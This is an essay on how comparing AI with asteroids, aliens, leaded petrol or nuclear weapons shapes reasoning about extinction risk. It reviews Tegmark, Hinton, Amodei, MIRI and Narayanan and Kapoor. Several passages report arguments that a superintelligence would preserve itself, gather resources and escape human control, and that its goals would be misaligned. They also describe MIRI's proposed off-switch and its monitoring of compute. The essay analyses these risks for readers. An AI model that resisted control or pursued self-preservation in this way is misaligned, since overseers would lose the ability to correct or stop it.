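# Threats that arrive and threats we build: how the choice of comparison shapes reasoning about AI risk

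## Dangers from outside and dangers people make

People who debate whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe rely heavily on comparisons with other dangers, because there has been no such catastrophe to study. The best-known comparison is in the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside two other dangers to whole societies, pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

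The three dangers in that sentence have different origins. A pandemic can begin when a virus passes from an animal to a person, without anyone planning it. A nuclear war begins with weapons that governments ordered and paid for. The AI systems that worried the signatories will exist only if somebody builds them, and some of the signatories run companies that are trying to build them.

A danger's origin may not matter much for the statement's own purpose, which is to set priorities, because extinction would be equally bad whatever caused it. Origin starts to matter when someone asks what to do. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, used both kinds of comparison in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Its director, Dan Hendrycks, called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb existed. He also recalled that the public was not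 thinking about pandemics before Covid-19, and wanted institutions in place so that AI would not catch people off guard. The physicists could still influence whether a bomb was built, while most people in 2019 could only prepare for a new virus.

### External and manufactured risk

In *Risk and Responsibility*, the sociologist Anthony Giddens (1999) divided risk into two kinds along these lines. One is external risk, which comes from events that strike a person unexpectedly, from outside, but happen often enough across a population for someone to predict the total. Nobody knows which worker will fall ill next year, but an actuary can estimate how many will, and an insurer can set a premium. Giddens saw the welfare state as insurance of this type on a national scale, which treated sickness, disablement and unemployment as "accidents of fate".

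Manufactured risk comes from human development, especially science and technology. People have very little historical experience of it, so they often do not know what the risks are, let alone how probable they are. Giddens's examples included global warming, BSE (a cattle disease whose danger to people was still uncertain in 1998), and the fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident, which had affected an unknown number of people, anywhere from hundreds to millions. Giddens noted that people dispute even whether such risks exist.

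The definition combines where a danger comes from with how well anyone can calculate it. The two often coincide, but not always. Unemployment is not a natural event, and it is external only from the standpoint of the worker who loses the job. An asteroid large enough to end civilisation does come from outside, yet no insurer has a claims record for it. In comparisons with AI, origin matters more than calculability. Defined by origin alone, an external hazard is a danger whose cause lies outside human decisions, and a manufactured hazard is one that human activity creates. Economists would call the first exogenous and the second endogenous.

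Even the origin people assign to a threat depends partly on their position. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann used "risk" for a possible loss that people trace to a decision-maker, and "danger" for one they trace to something outside themselves, such as God, nature or other people. Iguchi explains in *Risk Sociology and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* that, under this distinction, people who make a decision see the same possible loss differently from people who have no part in it. A reactor is a risk to the company that runs it and a danger to the town downwind. AI may well divide people in the same way. For a company's board, training a new model is a choice with drawbacks and benefits. People with no say in that choice experience the results much as they experience the weather. So a comparison with an external hazard can accurately describe a bystander's position even when the hazard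 is plainly man-made.

### How a comparison carries a conclusion across

An analogy is an inference from a familiar case (the source) to a new one (the target). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the basic form: the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too, or one like it.

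Philosophers judge such an argument by whether each likeness bears on the particular conclusion, not by how many likenesses there are, and they give more weight to likenesses of cause and structure than to superficial ones. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that they might well have inhabitants. The likenesses were real, but Reid had no account of how a moon or an orbit leads to life, and John Stuart Mill later thought that people knew far too little about what else might be relevant. Nobody has found a general rule for telling good analogies from bad ones.

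Psychologists make a similar distinction. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different things, whether or not the things are alike. Electric current does not look like water in a pipe, but voltage drives current against resistance much as a pressure difference drives water through the pipe. Once people have matched two cases this way, they infer that other parts of the system in the first case also hold in the second, and they then have to check each inference against the facts of the second case.

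The weak point in reasoning by comparison is recalling the right cases. Gentner describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino, who gave participants new scenarios that shared the structure of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked for a persuasive analogy. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent of participants used the film, compared with 30 per cent when the surface likeness was low. Experts in a subject are better at finding cases that share only structure, and in ordinary life the two kinds of likeness often go together. Not every comparison that comes readily to mind therefore deserves distrust, but a vivid case may crowd out a dull one that fits better.

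The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* lists 55 analogies for AI in current use, from brains and aliens to electricity and nuclear weapons. It judges each by how well it suits a given purpose and rejects none as simply wrong. Comparisons to nuclear technology are among the most common. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) bases this comparison on consequences rather than physics, since both technologies have peaceful and destructive uses and some failures of either would be irreversible. It also notes a difference that matters for control. Fission needs rare materials and complex plants, whereas anyone can copy an AI model cheaply once its developer has released the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

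Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful despite such differences, though critics often conclude otherwise. Hatz's reason is that many uses of the comparison never relied on close likeness. One example is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to one of the reviewed studies, the Soviet Union refused the plan because it suspected that the plan would cement American dominance. The lesson that rivals will not accept as fair a scheme that locks in one country's lead applies to AI too, even though software and uranium are very different.

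That is a good defence of making comparisons, but any particular conclusion still depends on the two things being alike in the relevant way. Suppose someone argues that the world would pay to stop an asteroid, and so should pay to stop an AI catastrophe. The fact that nobody built the asteroid doesn't matter if the argument is only meant to show that survival is worth a great deal of money. It matters a lot if the argument is meant to show that the money should go on defences, because people also have the option of not building the AI.

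### Reference classes

To estimate how likely something is or how it will unfold, people usually look for a reference class, a group of past cases to which they assign the new one. An insurer pricing a driver's policy looks at accidents among drivers in the same city, then narrows the group by age and type of car. The driver belongs to all of these groups, and each has its own accident rate. Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for defining probability as a frequency. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects other accounts, including the view that probability is a person's degree of belief.

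Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on the choice of reference class. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) collects classes for estimating the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence causes human extinction by 2070. Depending on how these are interpreted and combined, the starting estimate ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The weighted average was about 0.005 per cent for a class of other alleged threats to human survival, mostly external ones such as asteroids and supernovae. It was about 4 per cent, some 700 times higher, for a class of earlier inventions that had looked threatening. This gap accounts for much of the disagreement between people who see AI as one more improbable threat to survival and those who see it as a dangerous invention.

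There is reason to doubt the higher figure, though, because it depends mainly on how many inventions the analyst counts as threatening. The record contains some number *n* of threatening inventions and no extinctions. To get an estimate above zero, Freitas Groff started from a standard assumption (a Beta distribution with both parameters at one half), which in effect adds half an extinction and half a survival to the data. The estimate for the next invention is then 0.5 / (*n* + 1). Seven threatening inventions give about 6 per cent, and eighty give about 0.6 per cent. Freitas Groff's own results for this class cover nearly the same range.

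*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, rejects such probabilities as a basis for government action. Past crashes are a guide to future ones because much the same process produces both, but the essay argues that nothing in the record resembles building a superintelligent system (one that far surpasses people in general ability) or losing control of it. The essay makes an exception for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, can relate the energy of an impact to its frequency, and can extrapolate to large impacts that nobody has seen. This works because the system is purely physical, unlike companies, which respond to forecasts, prices and rivals. Asteroid risk, the extinction risk that people can calculate best, is therefore a poor model for the probability of an AI catastrophe.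 The essay accepts that people can still learn from history without numbers.

### Six cases

The table sets AI beside five dangers that people commonly compare with it, or could.

| Case | Who or what causes the danger | Who profits from the cause | Does the probability depend on a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | A rock on a collision course | Nobody | Not the approach; a decision to deflect the rock could prevent the impact |
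| Natural pandemic | A microbe that passes from animals to people | Nobody from the microbe itself; farmers and traders from some of the contact that lets it cross | Partly: on how people farm, trade and travel |
| Laboratory-released pathogen | Researchers who collect or alter a microbe, and whoever lets it out | Laboratories and their funders, through the research | Yes: on which experiments go ahead and under what precautions |
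| Nuclear weapons | Governments that build and keep them | Governments, in power over rivals; arms manufacturers, in contracts | Yes: on building, keeping and launching, though false alarms also play a part |
| Leaded petrol | Companies that put lead in fuel | Makers of the additive and sellers of the fuel | Yes: on selling it and on allowing its sale |
| AI | Companies that train and release the most capable systems | Developers, their investors and their customers | Yes: on whether, when and how to build |

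Some rows include both external and manufactured risks. "Pandemics", in the 2023 statement, covers both natural outbreaks and laboratory escapes, so a reader can take it to mean either. Giddens similarly questioned whether the storms that had nearly ruined the Lloyd's insurance market were entirely natural, since climate change may have contributed to them.

The last column matters for forecasts. In *The Problem* (2024), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, write that they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. That forecast is conditional on someone building it. In the simplest case, the overall chance of extinction from superintelligent AI is the chance that people build it multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. Someone who puts those at 10 per cent and 50 per cent arrives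 at 5 per cent, as does someone who puts them at 100 per cent and 5 per cent. The first person has most to gain from keeping the chance of building low, and the second from making the system safer. A single figure for an asteroid impact doesn't combine human choices with physical risk in this way, at least until somebody can deflect an asteroid.

In December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI chiefs all signed the 2023 statement. These models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code. More than a billion people use AI, but the methods for making models behave as intended and for monitoring them are still imperfect.

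Questions about incentives, blame, stopping and warning have different answers in different rows of the table. For example, sellers of leaded petrol earned more with every litre they sold, while nobody earns more when an asteroid comes closer. Beck (1986), in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, considered it normal for advanced industrial societies to produce risks systematically as they produce wealth.

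Unlike an asteroid, a manufactured hazard is caused by people, but often so many are to blame that nobody answers for the harm. Beck called this organised irresponsibility.

People can deflect an asteroid or take shelter from it, and they can withdraw a dangerous product from sale. Nuclear weapons are harder to classify, because people made them and could dismantle them, but each government that has them watches what the others do.

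Astronomers can warn of an asteroid by tracking it and publishing its orbit for others to check. With a product, the company that sells it may hold much of the early evidence, and people may still be disputing whether it is dangerous after the harm has begun.

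## The view that AI is best seen as something on its way to us

Suppose astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, and half of them gave it at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. Most people would expect governments to try to deflect it. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay for Time magazine, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) argued that AI researchers had already given an equally serious warning about AI, and that the most influential responses had been denial, mockery and resignation. A month earlier, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the essay was partly a reply to objections.

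In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, about half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023, the share was between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question.

If an astronomer gave an asteroid a 10 per cent chance of hitting Earth, further observations of its orbit would soon move that figure towards zero or certainty, as they moved the odds for asteroid 2024 YR4 towards zero in 2025. More years of work may not settle an AI researcher's estimate in the same way, because it depends partly on what companies decide to do. This hardly matters for Tegmark's purpose, because if a precise 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a large effort, a rough one probably does too.

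### Thirteen excuses

Tegmark borrowed the comparison from Adam McKay's 2021 film *Don't Look Up*, in which astronomers discover a comet (an asteroid in Tegmark's retelling) that is about to destroy humanity. They have a workable plan to deflect it, but cannot compete with celebrity gossip, lobbyists and political expediency. Each of the essay's thirteen headings is an excuse for ignoring the asteroid, and under each Tegmark answers a common reason for not worrying about superintelligence.

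The asteroid comparison works well under the early headings, which are about whether the danger exists and how soon it might come. "There is no asteroid" stands for the belief that only brains can have human-level intelligence. Tegmark replies that intelligence is information processing, which silicon can do as well as carbon. "It won't hit us for a long time" covers the computer scientist Andrew Ng's remark in 2016 that worrying about AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Tegmark counters by citing Hinton, who had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less.

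Tegmark uses the phrase "The asteroid will stop before hitting us" for the expectation that AI will reach human level and stay there. He answers it with an argument from the mathematician I. J. Good. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Each round might take weeks or hours rather than the years that human research takes. Some experts doubted that language models could improve themselves this quickly ("The asteroid will almost stop"). Tegmark replies that Good never assumed the design would stay the same, and that a capable AI could look for better designs than language models.

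Other people accept that superintelligence is coming and expect to live with it comfortably. Tegmark summarizes their view as "We'll be fine even if the asteroid hits us". One argument against this view is that a superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal would try to preserve itself and gather resources, and people could die as a side effect. People drove the West African black rhino to extinction without hating it, because they were cleverer and had other plans for its habitat and horns.

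Critics say that talk of extinction distracts from bias, job losses and surveillance. Tegmark replies that nobody would keep quiet about an inbound asteroid because it distracted from climate change. His reply is fair if AI does pose a risk of extinction, but many of those critics doubt that it does.

### Aliens on the way

Unlike a rock, aliens might have aims and react to what people do, and several people who worry about AI prefer to compare it with their arrival. An early version of the comparison appeared in the Independent in *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Frank Wilczek and Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They imagined that a superior alien civilisation sent humanity a text message saying it would arrive in a few decades. Humanity would hardly reply that it would leave the lights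 on, they argued, yet this was more or less how it was treating AI. They objected to this inaction, and ended by urging readers to ask what they could do now to improve the chances of getting the benefits and avoiding the risks.

The aliens in this comparison do not have to be hostile. In remarks reported by Fortune (2023), the historian Yuval Noah Harari imagined aliens who would arrive in five years, might be nice and might cure cancer. He thought people would still be terrified because the aliens would take away their control of the world.

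Hinton has compared AI to aliens in two different ways. In May 2023, as he was leaving Google, he told The Spectator (*We may be history*, 2023) that it was "like aliens have landed on our planet" and that people had not noticed because the aliens spoke such good English. In this version the aliens are already here and the difficulty is recognising them. Hinton took up the same difficulty in *Living with Alien Beings*, a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and asked why the public was not more frightened. He also set out to rebut the idea that language models are "stochastic parrots", which string words together without understanding them.

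In the other version of the comparison, the aliens are still on their way. According to the notes to an interview on the podcast Keen On, Hinton thinks people should be as concerned about AI as if they had seen an invasion fleet through a telescope. He has also estimated a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, according to the session summary in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025).

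The alien fleet is a poor guide to what anyone should do, though, because it rules out Hinton's own remedy. He proposes that developers give AI systems strong maternal instincts, because mothers are the only model people have of powerful beings who care for weaker ones. Whether or not this could work, only someone making the aliens could try it. People facing a fleet sent by a truly superior civilisation might have no useful response. In the 2025 session Hinton also compared present AI systems to a cute tiger cub, which is closer to a manufactured hazard because somebody has to decide to keep the cub.

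### What an arriving danger gets across

The asteroid comparison conveys scale very well. Tegmark notes that people find it hard to fear what they have never experienced, and nobody has experienced extinction, but most people know what happened to the dinosaurs. The economist Edoardo Campanella (2024) used the comparison more modestly, to argue that an intelligence that could marginalise humanity might plausibly emerge, just as an asteroid might strike in the future. Neither use depends on where the danger comes from.

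If AI is like an arriving object, it also has an arrival date, and people have to finish preparing before then. Hawking and colleagues put the date a few decades away, Harari chose five years, and in January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought that AI more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields could be as little as one or two years away. Amodei also reports that Anthropic's models are already speeding up work on the next generation. The AI deadline is therefore partly a forecast of what the forecasters' own companies will do, and it moves when they work faster, whereas an asteroid would arrive on the same day however many people were studying it.

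A third attraction of the comparison is that an asteroid would threaten every country, so no government could hope to gain from the impact. Tegmark wants readers to see superintelligence the same way, as a race that neither the United States nor China can win because the only winner would be the machine. That follows if nobody could control it. Amodei also worries that an authoritarian government could use AI that does obey it to dominate other countries. Someone with that worry has reason to see a rival's AI as much more dangerous than an ally's, and will not be convinced by a comparison with an asteroid that threatens everyone equally.

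The comparison fits best for people who have no part in building AI, as Luhmann's distinction would suggest. A schoolteacher in Nairobi has about as much influence over the next training run in San Francisco as over the path of a comet, and can reasonably ask what protection there will be when the results arrive. Even for people who don't build AI, the comparison has limits, because a teacher in California can vote for legislators who regulate AI companies.

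Tegmark's argument also assumes that humanity would respond well to a real asteroid, and the record gives this some support. People have tracked the vast majority of dangerous asteroids, and in 2022 NASA successfully tested a way to deflect them. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who considers no other existential risk so well handled. Tegmark takes the contrast with AI as a sign of irrationality, but it could equally reflect a difference between the two problems, since tracking asteroids does not require any company to give up a product.

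### A valuable asteroid

Tegmark says that *Don't Look Up* used a comet to satirise the response to climate change, which is a manufactured hazard. The film replaced a danger that people cause by burning fuel with one that nobody causes, and then had to restore some of the human involvement. Its government abandons a mission to deflect the comet after a technology executive finds that it contains valuable minerals. Tegmark thinks the film is an even better parody of the response to AI than to climate change, and this may be because the comet remains a threat partly through human decisions.

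Tegmark's heading "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable" refers to the minerals in the film's comet. He uses it for people who oppose efforts to prevent superintelligence because it could bring great benefits. He accepts that a superintelligence with the right goals might end disease and poverty. But in the film, the comet is already approaching when somebody notices that it is worth money, whereas companies are building AI because they expect it to be valuable. A reader who takes the asteroid literally will think of greed as an obstacle to the rescue, but with AI it is also part of the cause.

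The objection to a pause that Tegmark heard most often was that China would not pause too, which he parodied as "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first." The line is funny because nobody would compete for an impact. But people who raise the objection think that the first country to build very capable AI will gain power over the others, so the joke works only on readers who already agree that such AI would escape control.

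Rivalry could also arise over a real asteroid once people can move one. Ord points out that methods for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it. An asteroid that a government had aimed would be a manufactured hazard, and people would ask the same questions about it as they do about weapons.

Several other headings make little sense for an asteroid, because the complaints under them are about the conduct of the people producing the danger, and nobody produces an asteroid. Under "We've already taken all necessary precautions", Tegmark lists four things people once thought it wise not to do with powerful AI: teach it to code, connect it to the internet, let anyone's software use it through a public interface, or start an arms race. He says the industry had done all four. Under "Don't talk about the asteroid", he observes that companies fear regulation and researchers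 fear losing their funding.

In answer to his thirteenth heading, "It's inevitable, so let's not try to avoid it", Tegmark drops the asteroid and describes humanity as racing towards a cliff, with time left to slow down and change course. People reach a cliff only if they keep moving, so it supports his main conclusion, that developers should pause, better than an asteroid does.

### The language of arrival among builders

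People who build AI also describe it as something that is coming. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) compared the public to someone who wakes in the dark and is told that the creatures in the room are only a pile of clothes on a chair. He insisted that AI is "a real and mysterious creature", then added that people had created it.

Amodei (2026) went further in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which opens with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer hopes to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence. Amodei writes that humanity is entering a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable", and is "about to be handed almost unimaginable power". Adolescence comes from within, unlike an external hazard, but nobody decides to go through it. The phrase "about to be handed" omits who is handing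 over the power, although Amodei's own company is among those doing so.

Amodei's main thought experiment has the same form. He asks the reader to suppose that a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, "were to materialize somewhere in the world" in about 2027. A national security adviser would have to ask whether the country was hostile, whether terrorists or a dictator could use its people, and what it would do to everyone else's jobs. These are good questions about a country that already exists, but the adviser has no chance to ask whether anyone should found it.

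Near the end of his essay, Amodei calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the method for building powerful AI is simple, so if one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody has a way to enforce an agreement with them. He thinks powerful AI was probably inevitable once people invented the transistor.

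Yet most of this long essay is about things that people can still decide. Amodei rejects the belief that doom is inevitable, and also the argument that a capable AI must end up seeking power, because in his experience models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and do not pursue one goal single-mindedly. On his account the outcome depends heavily on choices such as these:

- Developers can choose how to train a model's character, how much effort to put into examining its inner workings, and whether to publish what goes wrong. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons take up close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models, and Amodei fears that competitors will save the money.
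- Legislators can make developers disclose their safety practices, as laws in California and New York do, and can pass stricter rules if the evidence of danger grows.
- Democratic governments can refuse to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, and can tax the wealth it creates.
- Governments can keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from authoritarian countries. Amodei expects this to delay those countries by a few years, which the democracies could use to build more carefully.

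Almost everything here concerns how people build AI, who gets it first and what they do with it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who writes mostly about AI, finds this far too little. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he objects that Amodei describes a possible catastrophe and then proposes only a slight slowing of the pace, without discussing how to build the capacity to slow down later if necessary. He also quotes the critic Harlan Stewart, who accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic promised to act as though the situation might be very dangerous until there was enough evidence that it was not, whereas in his 2026 essay Amodei says drastic action should wait for stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger. Amodei defends his position by arguing that government rules also bind people who doubt the risk and may be right to, and that heavy-handed rules provoke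 a backlash.

The last item on the list is hard to reconcile with the word "inevitable". Amodei may well be right that someone would eventually have built powerful AI once transistors existed, but it does not follow that anyone has to build it in the next two years. His case for export controls assumes that governments can delay some builders by withholding chips, and he later called for slowing down. He had described the belief in inevitable doom as false and self-fulfilling. The belief that a technology is inevitable can be self-fulfilling in a similar way, because a company that expects its rivals to go ahead has a reason to go ahead too.

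## The view that AI is best seen as a product someone chooses to build

Nobody has to train the next large AI model. A board has to approve the money, a supplier has to sell the chips and researchers have to do the work, and any of them could refuse. People who compare AI with a manufactured product, such as leaded petrol or cigarettes, conclude from this that nobody can say how likely an AI catastrophe is without also saying what people will do.

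A climber deciding whether to go up a mountain in bad weather has the same problem on a small scale. She needs one estimate of her chance of dying if she climbs and another if she stays in the hut. A single estimate for the weekend doesn't help, because her risk depends on the decision she is trying to make.

The overall chance of an AI catastrophe is *bp* + (1 − *b*)*q*, where *b* is the chance that somebody builds superintelligence, *p* is the chance of catastrophe if they do, and *q* is the chance that weaker AI causes one if they don't. Multiplying *b* by *p* alone leaves out the risk from weaker AI. Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 80 per cent, *p* is 30 per cent and *q* is 1 per cent. The overall chance is then about 24 per cent. If governments agree on a ban that cuts *b* to 20 per cent, it falls to about 7 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new about how dangerous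 the technology is. Neither total helps governments decide whether to agree to the ban, because they need to compare 30 per cent with 1 per cent and weigh the difference against the benefits they would give up.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made this point in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the same day as the *Statement on AI Risk*. They wrote that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. An astronomer who reports an asteroid has no such option. They also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere supported creating such systems. A company head could answer the first challenge by saying that rivals would carry on regardless, but that would not answer the question about democratic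 support.

### The case against inevitability

If someone will build superintelligence whatever anyone else decides, *b* is 100 per cent and safety is the only thing left to work on. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued against the belief that this is inevitable in the Guardian in July 2025. According to its subtitle, his forthcoming book, *Obsolete*, will explain how to stop the industry's race. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, places Lovely and Amodei on opposite sides of a misleading argument. It thinks that AI is already in wide use, but that what this means will depend on the uses people design.

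Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, argues on a Carnegie Council podcast that technology reflects deliberate decisions about what to build and who benefits. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre calls the inevitability of superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate". He wants hard global limits to hold AI's general capability to roughly the human level, and thinks these would still allow an enormous industry making AI tools. So the decision is partly about which product to make, just as oil companies could choose to sell petrol with or without lead.

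James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks a belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling, and not only because companies compete. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), an essay for Noema magazine, he argues that investors fund AI because general AI seems near, researchers join the companies because the future seems to be there, and governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their own firms. Other kinds of AI research are then left short of money and people. He writes that technology leaders mean "you can't stop us" when they say nobody can stop progress.

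One of his supporting points is weaker now than when he made it. He observes that people have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the twentieth century, and that the date keeps slipping. By early 2026 Amodei was talking about it arriving in one or two years. But the account of money and talent following a prediction doesn't depend on the prediction being wrong. It suggests that *b* is below 100 per cent and depends on people's decisions, though not that any one company or government could lower it very far.

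People who see AI as a product someone chooses to build disagree widely about its risks. Some expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence, some think talk of extinction mainly helps AI companies, and some regard AI as a powerful but ordinary technology.

### Extinction if anyone builds it

MIRI puts *p* very high, at least with present methods. Its researchers see no reason for AI to stop at the human level. They point out that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and developers can redesign software far faster than evolution redesigns a brain. MIRI also expects a superintelligence to pursue its own goals, and expects those goals to be wrong because developers do not know how to reliably give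 a system the goals they choose.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote the best-known version of this argument, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The prediction in the title is conditional on someone building superhuman AI, and they have long tried to persuade people who might build it not to. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the book's website, they recall telling Sam Altman and Elon Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that starting the company seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also advised Dario Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to scale models up.

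Having failed to persuade the people building AI, MIRI now wants governments to be able to overrule them. In a briefing on extinction risk, MIRI (2024) proposes an "off-switch", which would protect people only if someone used it in time. Governments would identify who is doing advanced AI work, track the hardware, confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites, and decide in advance who can order a shutdown and how.

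### Who gains from talk of extinction

O'Sullivan thinks the companies benefit from their own warnings, because a developer that warns of a catastrophe and offers to prevent it looks indispensable, and because questions about machines that do not exist replace questions about working conditions, bias and accountability. He gives the example of an American executive order on AI, which mentioned labour and discrimination but placed its strongest requirements on large models and on future systems above a certain amount of computing power. Meanwhile, software times the movements of Amazon's warehouse workers, and hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, look at images of abuse so that AI can learn to filter them.

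O'Sullivan also recounts how OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. O'Sullivan concludes that talk of saving humanity gave way as soon as it conflicted with the interests of capital. The episode is also a problem for the product view, because a named body with the formal power to say no tried to use some of that power and could not enforce its decision.

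The computer scientist Cal Newport distrusts the companies for a different reason. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic don't know how to build superintelligence, and that chasing it makes them reckless. Newport accepts that money may play a part, but his contacts have persuaded him that sincere belief drives much of the worst conduct. He therefore considers the builders' warnings sincere but mistaken. He also points out that many impressive AI systems, such as those that drive cars or study proteins, owe little to the large language models he wants to rein in. He is too confident about the technology, since AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code, but his argument that the harms are avoidable doesn't depend on that confidence.

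Yudkowsky and Soares reply that executives' motives cannot settle how a smart machine would behave. The danger may be real or imaginary whether or not warning of it is profitable. They accept that motives bear on how far to trust the executives, but they and others gave the same warning years before the companies existed, when they had nothing to sell. They also note that in 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then left it out when he listed his concerns to Congress in 2023. The omission would be odd if he were using the threat of extinction to promote his company, though he signed the *Statement on AI Risk* two weeks later.

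O'Sullivan's complaint fits the companies much better than it fits MIRI, which wants to shut down the part of their business that the companies value most. His own proposals include requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they deploy it, and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. MIRI would want similar but far stricter measures. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, published on the Indian news site Newslaundry, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept both that Amodei, Altman and Musk may have selfish reasons for backing a slowdown and that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic.

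### A powerful but ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the 2023 reply to the *Statement on AI Risk*, later developed a fuller alternative with Sayash Kapoor, a fellow computer scientist at Princeton. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that people can control AI with familiar methods and that its effects, though not minor, will spread over decades. They expect this pace because companies have to turn a new method into products, and customers then have to reorganise their work around those products. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned the factories around the production line.

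On this view, benefits and harms arise when people use AI, not when a laboratory develops it. A hospital can refuse to let a model prescribe drugs, a bank can limit what it may spend, and a regulator can ground an aircraft that relies on it. MIRI worries most about one decision, whether to build superintelligence, while Narayanan and Kapoor see many later decisions that could keep a capable system from causing a disaster. They think *p* in the formula also depends on what people choose.

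They therefore decline when critics who expect superintelligence within a few years repeatedly ask them to describe the world of 2035. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, because people could still bring about very different futures.

Narayanan and Kapoor do, however, compare catastrophic misalignment (an advanced AI doing enormous damage by acting against its developer's or user's intentions) to the asteroid 2024 YR4. They call both risks "speculative", since research might show that the true risk is zero. They contrast this with nuclear war, which depends on how events unfold. Under the formula, AI risk appears to be a mixture of the two kinds, because research on machines might settle much of *p* but will not settle *b*.

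Kapoor and Narayanan have since qualified their position. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of the economy but not of the dangers, and asked whether AI is normal at all. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they acknowledge that organisations' slow adoption of AI does not hold back attackers, and that the transition will not be smooth by default. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They still prefer resilience, meaning defences spread across society, to restrictions on what companies may release, and expect such restrictions to gain a few months at most.

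### Trial and error

Most dangerous products hurt people a few at a time, in places where others can see what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor describe Epic's program for warning hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. The program relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and early aircraft all killed people before regulators forced their owners to improve. Failures like these leave people able to try again, but correction does not always follow. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the case of social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the product causes.

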